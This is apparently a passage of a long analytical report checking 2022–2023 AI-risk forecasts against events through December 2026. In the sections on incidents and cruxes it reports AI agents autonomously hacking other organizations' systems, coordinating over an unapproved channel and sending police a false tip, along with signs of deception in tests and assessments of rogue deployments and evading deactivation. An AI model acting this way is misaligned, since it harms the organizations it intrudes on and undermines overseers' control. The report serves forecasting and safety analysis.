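Participants in the 2022 tournament, unlike those in the 2023 study, stood to gain from being right about the near future. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a first set of scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By then 38 of 172 questions had formally resolved, counting each part of a question separately. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon dioxide removal. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts.

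### Equal scores and a shared mistake

The study compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own fields. The tournament's most accurate group beat its least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations. That is roughly the gap between the median forecaster and one at the 57th percentile, and it could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile.

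The typical participant nevertheless failed to beat two mechanical rules, one based on no change and the other on the current trend continuing. The Forecasting Research Institute puts this down partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. People who expect little to happen score well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

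AI changed quickly, and there the same caution was costly. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
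| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad result came ten years before the superforecasters' median date and five years before the experts'.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, so they were more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI. This probably helps explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall.

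The AI results favor the experts, and Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how strongly. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratios for the three benchmarks are 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. The four results are not independent, because the unexpectedly fast improvement of large language models lay behind all of them. Someone who started with even odds on which group had the better picture of AI progress should therefore probably end up much closer to the odds that one such result would justify, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be correct only if the results were independent.

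Forecasters had made similar errors before. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks through the forecasting company Hypermind. A year later, AI's scores were at the far upper end of what the forecasters had considered possible, and higher than Steinhardt and other experts had expected. Steinhardt then registered personal forecasts for MATH and MMLU and, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), scored them alongside those of Hypermind, Metaculus and the tournament's participants.

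A later review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), reports that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd had the best-calibrated forecasts, meaning that their probabilities best matched what happened. Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. Two years of results on a few benchmarks are limited evidence, but they suggest that the superforecasters' trouble with AI was more than one unlucky guess. The second-year deadline was June 30, 2023, just too late for the two camps of the 2023 study to discuss the results.

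### Accuracy and the year 2100

When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the tournament's results in 2023, it planned to compare people's accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050. It hoped that a good short-range record would show whose long-range forecasts deserve trust. In the first part of that comparison, researchers found no link between short-run accuracy and worry about AI. They divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and looked at what each group thought about the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

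This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The questions covered several subjects, so a participant who had foreseen AI's progress could lose that advantage by being too optimistic about hydrogen. Thirty-eight questions also measure one person's skill only roughly, and random measurement error pushes any correlation toward zero. A better test would compare accuracy on the AI questions alone with forecasts of risk from AI, but it would rest on only four closely related results.

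There is a more basic reason why success with benchmarks can't settle the argument about catastrophe. In 2023 both camps already thought it very likely that someone would build powerful AI by 2100. If only an AI of that kind could cause an existential catastrophe, then

P(U) = P(powerful AI) × P(U | powerful AI).

Dividing each camp's final forecast of catastrophe by its forecast of powerful AI gives a risk, if powerful AI arrives, of about 0.13 percent for the skeptics (0.12 / 0.90) and 23 percent for the concerned group (20 / 0.88). The division is only approximate because these forecasts are medians. Almost all of the disagreement is about this conditional risk, while benchmark scores mostly bear on whether powerful AI will arrive. They measure what a system can do on a test, but not what it would try to do if nobody could stop it or how governments would respond to early accidents.

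Timing matters somewhat, because an early arrival leaves more dangerous years before 2100 and less time to prepare. The superforecasters of 2022 accepted this when they more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction, assuming such AI would come by 2070. A forecaster at their median of 0.38 percent who quadrupled it would reach about 1.5 percent, still half of the AI experts' 3 percent.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of an influential book on superintelligence, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. A yes would multiply the odds in the experts' favor by nine, while a no would lower them by only about 8 percent, because both groups expected a no.

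### Nobody has asked everyone again

Little is known about whether these surprises changed anyone's forecast of catastrophe. As of December 2026, nobody has published a second round of risk forecasts from the tournament's participants or from the two camps of 2023. The only partial exception is the early 2024 survey in which two of seven superforecasters from the 2023 study had become more worried, but it took place more than a year before the olympiad result.

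The nearest substitute is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that began in the summer of 2025. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* says the panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, it can measure changes of view that a series of separate surveys would miss.

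The first repeated question was about AI's importance, not its dangers. Panelists forecast what level AI would reach by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the summer of 2025 with their answers in April and May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

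The gap between the two groups therefore fell by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, mainly because the superforecasters moved further. In 2025 they most often chose a technology of the decade as the most likely level, and in 2026 they most often chose a technology of the century. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11 percent dropped by more than one.

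On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. The panel forecast when an AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the experts' was 2030. Both groups gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the superforecasters expect it in 2047 and the experts in 2050. Superforecasters as a group have probably given up much of their old doubt about the pace of AI, though these aren't the people who took part in 2022.

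The superforecasters had come closer to the experts on how much AI will matter, but they were still more hopeful. About 70 percent of them thought AI would be good for the United States overall in the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of the experts.

### The panel's forecasts of catastrophe

The panel made its forecasts of catastrophe between May 19 and June 10, 2026. As in the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant that at least a tenth of humanity would die within five years. The experts' overall medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), appear below next to the 2022 medians.

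| Catastrophe caused by AI | AI experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Panel experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5% |

Any of several differences between the 2022 tournament and the panel could have lowered the median from 12 to 5 percent without anyone changing their mind, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The 2022 column comes from about 30 people who had agreed to spend months thinking about threats to humanity, and many of the tournament's experts had links to the effective altruism movement. The panel is ten times as large and includes economists, industry leaders and policy researchers. Its members answer a survey, whereas the tournament's participants argued in teams and tried to persuade one another.

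The row for 2030 is misleading in another way. The 2022 experts' 0.35 percent covers about eight years, while the panel's 0.3 percent covers about four and a half, so the newer figure is roughly one and a half times as high per year.

The institute's published summaries don't include a matching median for the panel's superforecasters or earlier medians from its experts on the same questions. So even within the panel, no change in forecasts of catastrophe has been measured yet.

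The survey does show how the pace of progress affects the panel's view of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and the experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 2 percent. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and the median is 10 percent. An expert who held all the median views and became certain of rapid progress would therefore double their estimate from 5 to 10 percent. That is still half of the concerned group's 20 percent, even though the survey's definition of disaster is much easier to meet.

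Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave laws and institutions less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether the harm would ever reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first, much as several skeptics had argued in 2023. People can evidently expect AI to do serious harm and still think it will stop far short of extinction. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70 percent, higher than the experts' 62 percent.

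The institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. In September 2026 the median forecast of four leading models was 12.3 percent for a catastrophe by 2100, more than twice the panel experts' figure and almost the same as the AI experts' figure from 2022. That match may mean little, since the models' training data probably included the tournament's results. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. In July 2026 one AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, but neither a benchmark score nor a superforecaster's record can include answers about the second half of the century.

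### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

A survey of AI progress in 2025 is another test of whether worried people predict the near term better. Epoch AI analyzed forecasts from 421 people, whom AI Digest had recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance of "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, if machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Most therefore held views fairly close to the concerned group's.

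| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
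| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These people forecast benchmark results much better than the tournament's participants had, but their task was easier because they were looking about one year ahead instead of three and had seen GPT-4 and its successors. Some of their errors were underestimates of risk. For example, they gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

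Epoch compared accuracy by when people expected machines to surpass human workers, not by how dangerous they thought this would be. Those who expected it by 2030 tended to give higher forecasts for the benchmarks. Those who expected it later were very slightly more accurate, though the difference could be chance. People who thought the risk was high might still have been better forecasters, but the sample had so few unconcerned people that this would have been hard to detect.

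People with very different expectations can also make the same benchmark forecasts. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that transformative AI is decades away. A crucial difference is how much they think a benchmark score reveals about progress toward replacing human workers. Another year of rising scores can leave such a disagreement unresolved.

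Forecasts made after the tournament have also tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in one early wave of LEAP, the experts' median forecast for a coding benchmark at the end of 2030 was 33 percent, and that AI reached this score soon after the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), panel member Benjamin Todd checked a range of such forecasts against events and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts, but AI had reached 94 percent by September.

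AI researchers also underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

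Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in that scenario. This supports at least one group of worried forecasters, though the organization that published the scenario also estimated the pace. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, which fits the skeptics' view in 2023 that new abilities would take a long time to turn into power over the world. Revenue fits that view less well. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion.

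## The 2023 cruxes against events up to December 2026

In 2023 the two camps said what they would conclude from 37 possible events, and a few of those events have since happened or come close. The clearest case is mathematics, where AI has solved two of the problems listed in one question. Both camps had expected to learn very little from this. A series of incidents in 2026 bears more directly on their disagreement. AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organizations' computers, which comes close to meeting two cruxes but doesn't clearly meet either.

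The table gives medians from Rosenberg and colleagues, with the concerned group's figure first and the skeptics' second. The last column shows how events compare with the written criteria. These comparisons are not formal resolutions, because most deadlines fall in 2030 and several questions need a panel's ruling.

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Risk of catastrophe if yes | Position in December 2026 |
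|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | Appears met |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 0.20% | Parity on a different test |
| Developers disable or destroy an AI that sought power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | Behavior appears to qualify, response probably doesn't |
| ARC Evals (now METR) or a similar body finds three dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | Not met, some evidence for parts of it |
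| An AI shows it can deceive human experts for a sustained period | 15% / 5% | 18% / 0.22% | Signs of deception, criteria vague |
| AI causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in three days | 17% / 3% | 32% / 0.25% | Nothing close |
| Two major powers officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | No declaration of war |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% / 70% | 25% / 0.12% | Length achieved, reliability open to dispute |
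| US requires testing before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | No federal AI law |
| International AI safety body with the US and China | 25% / 15% | 17% / 0.10% | Open |
| International pause of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% | Only pauses by a single company |
| 15% of Americans name AI as the top problem | 5% / 5% | 25% / 0.13% | Far below at the end of 2025 |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | Open |
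| Superforecasters' median for AI risk reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | No new survey of them |

Because these are medians, a row doesn't describe any one person's reasoning. On the mathematics question, for example, the concerned group's medians were a 10 percent chance of a yes, a 20 percent risk if the answer was yes and a 23.75 percent risk if it was no. One person with all three answers would have to put the present risk at 23.4 percent, but the group's starting median was 25 percent. The median after a yes may be lower just because a different person was in the middle, so it is weak evidence that anyone thought a mathematical proof would make AI safer.

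### Two famous problems in mathematics

The mathematics question asked whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Collatz conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and keep repeating this with the result, you will always reach 1. The mathematician David Hilbert presented his 23 problems at the start of the 20th century. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each.

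Either of two proofs from 2026 would be enough to resolve this crux as a yes. In September, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settles one of the Millennium problems, because the Clay Institute's official statement accepts a breakdown under such a force as a solution. In November, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and is on both Hilbert's list and the Clay Institute's.

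The test of whether AI was responsible for a solution is easy to pass. Researchers at Open Philanthropy would have to agree that the key pieces came from prompting an AI system. It doesn't matter who wrote the prompts, how much mathematicians helped or whether the Clay Institute has paid the prize. OpenAI's proof clearly passes, because AI agents found it. For the Riemann hypothesis, the researchers might have to look into how much of the argument came from the AI, but one solution is enough to meet the criteria.

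The skeptics had given this twice the probability that the concerned group did, so their forecast was better on this question. It was still low, and later forecasters did no better. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. A single miss at 5 percent proves little, since one such event in 20 should happen. Alexander's stronger point is that forecasters have underestimated AI every year, although some of the experts Alexander spoke to did not think forecasting AI was a special problem.

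Judging by the camps' forecasts, the proofs should cause almost no alarm. The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12 percent if the answer was yes and 0.10 percent if it was no. The median skeptic expected to learn nothing from the answer, and the median concerned participant expected to learn 0.29 percent of the maximum. These small effects make sense because both camps already thought AI would become very capable by 2100 and disagreed mainly about what would happen then.

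However, the question was only whether AI would solve such a problem by 2030, not when. Someone who gave this a 20 percent chance in 2023, spread evenly over the years to 2030, would have given about an 11 percent chance to a solution by September 2026. Someone who began with 10 percent would have given about 5 percent. A participant could therefore react to the yes exactly as promised and still become more worried because it came so early. We can't tell from the 2023 forecasts how much an early yes should count.

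### A contest with superforecasters

Another question was whether, in 2030, an AI system would be more accurate than the median forecast of a team of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. Half the questions would come with a long series of past figures, such as the price of oil or the number of US flu cases. The rest, such as one about a close race for mayor in a small New York town, would not.

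In the summer of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its objections point to several of the differences between ForecastBench and the written test of 2023.

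ForecastBench compares new AI models with superforecasters who answered questions in July 2024, mostly working alone and seldom revising their answers. The institute uses a statistical method to account for the two years since then, and Good Judgment argues that this becomes less reliable every month. The 2023 test compares the AI with the median forecast of ten superforecasters who answer the same questions. The 2022 tournament showed that a median is harder to beat than a typical individual's forecast. Good Judgment also says that superforecasters do better when they discuss their forecasts in teams. The 2023 criteria use the word "team" but don't specify whether its members may talk to one another.

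The questions differ as well. ForecastBench takes questions about real-world events from public forecasting sites, but some of these, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, concern well-documented data. The 2023 test would need 50 questions more like the mayor's race. The difference could matter a great deal if AI models are copying other forecasts, because few small-town elections have a market to copy. The institute found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, and Good Judgment complains that nobody has checked whether the current leaders do the same.

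The evidence from other contests is mixed. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest rates, in which an AI system only matched the market, which superforecasters have regularly beaten. It also cites the quarterly contests on Metaculus, where professional forecasters have led language models by a large margin. Alexander says AI now equals or beats top humans in another contest, the Metaculus Cup. Both could be right, since the strongest AI forecasters are specialized systems, and Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT about six months behind them.

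The criterion has not yet been met, and strictly it can't be met before 2030. It also requires AI to beat a live team, and so far AI has only tied with individuals who answered in 2024. But AI needs only a modest improvement and has more than three years to make it, so a yes seems likely if anyone runs the test. After a yes, the skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe would be 0.20 percent, compared with 0.10 percent after a no. The concerned group's median would be 26 percent after a yes and 21 percent after a no.

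### Agents in other organizations' systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had autonomously broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identifies the AI as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards for a test because it expected the test environment to keep the model isolated.

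*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), from the Associated Press, lists more cases that came to light over the next three months. Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had done the same to three companies, and Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company. Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government portal for health statistics, although it reached no personal information.

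Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others that AI agents pursue aims of their own. Anthropic had given its models a hacking exercise against a fictional target, and the Google and Meta cases also happened during tests of hacking ability. An agent that attacks a real company during such an exercise has arguably followed its instructions but hit the wrong target. The Hugging Face case is harder to explain this way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research, describes agents that coordinated the hack over several days through a channel nobody had approved.

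In another case, Anthropic gave its Claude Haiku 4.5 model the harmless job of inventing and carrying out sample tasks on random web pages. The model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the tip was marked as spam. Nobody had asked the model to attack or deceive anyone, but the result was also trivial.

Anthropic found its three intrusions by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in every 47,000. A small study would easily miss behavior that rare, but a company that runs this many tests should expect to see it again. Less dramatic surprises seem to be much more common. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior.

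After the Hugging Face breach, three state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called on AI companies to agree on a safety pact. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their statement that the agents' behavior should be "a warning shot to us all". The 2023 study also had a question labeled "warning shot", but it required more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days. None of the 2026 incidents is known to have killed anyone or done damage near that scale, so someone who had promised to react to a "warning shot" in the study's sense would not have to do so yet.

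The study's question about cyberattacks sounds closer, but it also set a high bar. For a yes, at least half of the ten most expensive attacks before 2030 would have to rely on AI, and a security breach would have to kill or injure at least 100 people. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would be 21 percent whether the answer was yes or no. So in 2023, neither camp regarded hacking with AI as much of a guide to the larger danger. A separate question covered AI that hacks without being told to.

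### Whether a developer disabled such a system

The skeptics' fourth-ranked crux was whether AI developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own systems after it showed "power-seeking behavior". Under the criteria, any one of seven kinds of behavior counts. Two of them are hacking and taking steps to get around the developers' limits, as long as the AI acts autonomously.

| Written condition | OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach |
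|---|---|
| The developers created the system themselves | Met |
| It cost at least $10 million to develop | Almost certainly met, since it was a leading model |
| It showed at least one of the listed behaviors | Appears met |
| The developers then tried to disable or destroy it, by choice or because a regulator made them | Doubtful |

OpenAI took two steps that might bear on the last condition. On September 26 it announced a pause in training its most advanced models, the second since July according to Parekh. Two days later it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Delaying a release leaves the system intact, and a company can end a training pause whenever it likes. A generous judge might still accept that OpenAI had disabled the paused models for a while. But the criteria refer to one system throughout, so the judge would also need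 evidence that the paused models were the ones that had misbehaved.

An even more generous reading would count stopping a running program as disabling it. Somebody presumably stopped the agents that were attacking Hugging Face, so on this reading the question would have been settled in July. But this would make the condition about cost nearly pointless, because the $10 million is spent on developing a model, and stopping one run doesn't change the model.

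OpenAI's critics in Washington thought it had done too little. In a letter of September 9, Senator Josh Hawley called the company "reckless" for continuing its testing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. The part of the criteria about regulators was not met either. Two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, but a bill can't force anyone to shut anything down unless it becomes law.

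For now, the best answer is that the behavior qualifies but the response does not. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 30 percent after a yes and 17.8 percent after a no, and the skeptics' was 0.20 and 0.12 percent. The agents did the same things either way, so it would be odd for anyone's view of the year 2100 to depend on how a judge reads the word "disable". Participants may have assumed that developers would shut down an expensive system only if its behavior were frightening. If so, a company that keeps its system running after such behavior might worry them more than one that shuts it down.

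The related question about deception is harder to judge. It required a "significant concrete example" of a leading model that could deceive human experts for a sustained period. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that a British safety evaluation found in August 2026 that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions online and showed signs of deception. Showing signs of deception falls short of deceiving experts for a sustained period, but the criteria don't specify how long the deception must last, how many experts it must fool or who decides.

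### METR and the three abilities

The strongest convergent crux of 2023 requires METR, or a body with similar aims, to conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach covered one incident and is not a finding about all three abilities. Entering another company's systems shows that an agent has some ability to gain access to resources, but not that it can copy itself or keep running when people try hard to stop it.

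In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable models and to internal information for a broader assessment. PulseAugur's *METR*, an AI-written summary of METR's report, says that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission. It adds that these deployments would not have withstood serious security measures, so the answer on the third ability is close to no.

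The assessment is already somewhat out of date because it predates the summer's incidents and newer models. METR planned to repeat the exercise periodically, and the deadline is December 31, 2030. Other evaluators could also supply the conclusion if a panel decided their aims were similar enough to METR's. Candidates might include the group behind the British evaluation and Transluce, a research lab that has linked an attempted hack of a US government website to agents that seemed to come from OpenAI.

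A skeptic doesn't have to wait for that conclusion before changing their forecast. Take an imaginary skeptic who holds the group's median answers, with a 1 percent chance of a yes, a risk of 1 percent after a yes and 0.1 percent after a no. This person's overall forecast is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109 percent.

Suppose the events of 2026 persuade this skeptic that the chance of a yes is now 20 percent. If the other two answers stay the same, the forecast becomes

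0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.28 percent,

or about two and a half times as high. Doing the same for an imaginary member of the concerned group, whose chance of a yes goes from 25 to 50 percent, raises the forecast only from 23.3 to 23.9 percent. The 20 and 50 percent are invented, and real participants might also change what they would conclude from a yes. Still, a skeptic who took the incidents seriously and left the forecast of catastrophe untouched would owe an explanation, even though the question is years from resolution.

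James, a skeptic, objected in 2023 that a yes might mean little, because models could have the three abilities only barely. The 2026 intrusions partly answer this objection because they reached real companies, but they also partly support it because most of them began with a test that people had set up badly.

### Code, laws and other people's opinions

Both camps thought AI would probably be able to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code reliably before 2030. AI agents now write much longer programs, but few programs of even 10,000 lines are free of bugs, whether people or AI wrote them. The study took the question from Metaculus, and the outcome will depend on how strictly a judge interprets "reliably" and "bug-free". A yes would not change the skeptics' median risk estimate, while the concerned group's would be 25 percent after a yes and 16 percent after a no.

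On mandatory testing in the United States, events so far favor the skeptics. Congress has discussed AI for three years without passing a federal law, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, whereas the European Union has a law and requires incidents to be reported. The question refers only to "regulation", so an order or a rule under an existing law might be enough, and there is still time for one. If none appears, the skeptics will have given the right answer a 90 percent chance and the concerned group a 20 percent chance. That 4.5 to 1 ratio would favor the skeptics' view of American politics, though not necessarily their view of catastrophe.

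Besides having the right budget and members, an international body must promote standards for AI development and verify that members follow them. Leaders of alignment organizations must also agree that the people who run it understand existential risk well. Summits, joint statements and an emergency telephone line would not be enough. OpenAI's pauses don't count toward the question about a six-month pause because that question requires enforced international agreements.

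The Gallup question about public concern is also far from resolving yes. At the end of 2025, only about 0.6 percent of Americans named computers or technology of any kind as the country's top problem. Surveys that ask directly about AI are a poor guide to this question, because people can be very worried about AI and still name the cost of living or the government when asked for the top problem.

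For the question about the five alignment researchers, at least three would have to say that their estimate has halved, and a judge would have no baseline for a researcher who never stated a number in 2023. Nate Soares, one of the five, is unlikely to say this, since he co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and without him three of the other four would have to. The incidents of 2026 also don't make a theoretical solution to alignment look any nearer, since OpenAI said of the Australian case that its models "took actions we did not intend".

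### Reactions from skeptics and worried writers

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long been worried about AI, writes in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) that the METR report matched earlier predictions about dangerous AI more closely, and in more ways at once, than even a worried reader had thought possible. Mowshowitz suggests that people would have dismissed the report as too obvious if it had been fiction.

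A successful prediction should usually shift the views of the people who doubted it more than those of the people who made it. Suppose the incident was twice as likely under the worried view as under the calm view. Someone who was 90 percent sure of the worried view should then move to about 95 percent, while someone who was 10 percent sure should move to about 18 percent. The skeptics' reactions are therefore more informative than those of writers who feel vindicated.

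Some critics reject the description of what happened. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues, though it acknowledges in its headline that recent events have led increasingly concerned researchers to call for a slowdown. Ortutay also mentions critics of the industry who blame many of the incidents on the companies' poor security.

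Blaming the companies is reasonable, at least for the cases that began with a badly configured test, but it offers limited reassurance because the skeptics' case in 2023 relied partly on people keeping dangerous AI under control. That argument is weaker if leading companies can't reliably isolate a model during a test of its hacking ability, whether or not the model "wanted" anything. A skeptic could reply that nobody was badly hurt and that the companies found the problems and are now fixing them. Events only partly support this reply. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took too long to disclose its agent's intrusion, and Google confirmed its cases only after a newspaper asked.

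The political response could lower the concerned group's forecasts. In 2023, three of its members had become less worried when policymakers and the public began to take AI seriously. In 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI", where METR's president, Chris Painter, said that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Someone who lowered a forecast in 2023 because of the growing attention might see the hearing as a reason to lower it again, but the incidents that led to the hearing as a reason to raise it.

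Outsiders would have trouble checking any of this for the 22 participants, because they appear under aliases. If Riley or Yael now wrote about the Hugging Face breach under a real name, readers could not compare the article with what its author had promised. Only the institute, or a participant willing to give up the alias, can make that comparison.
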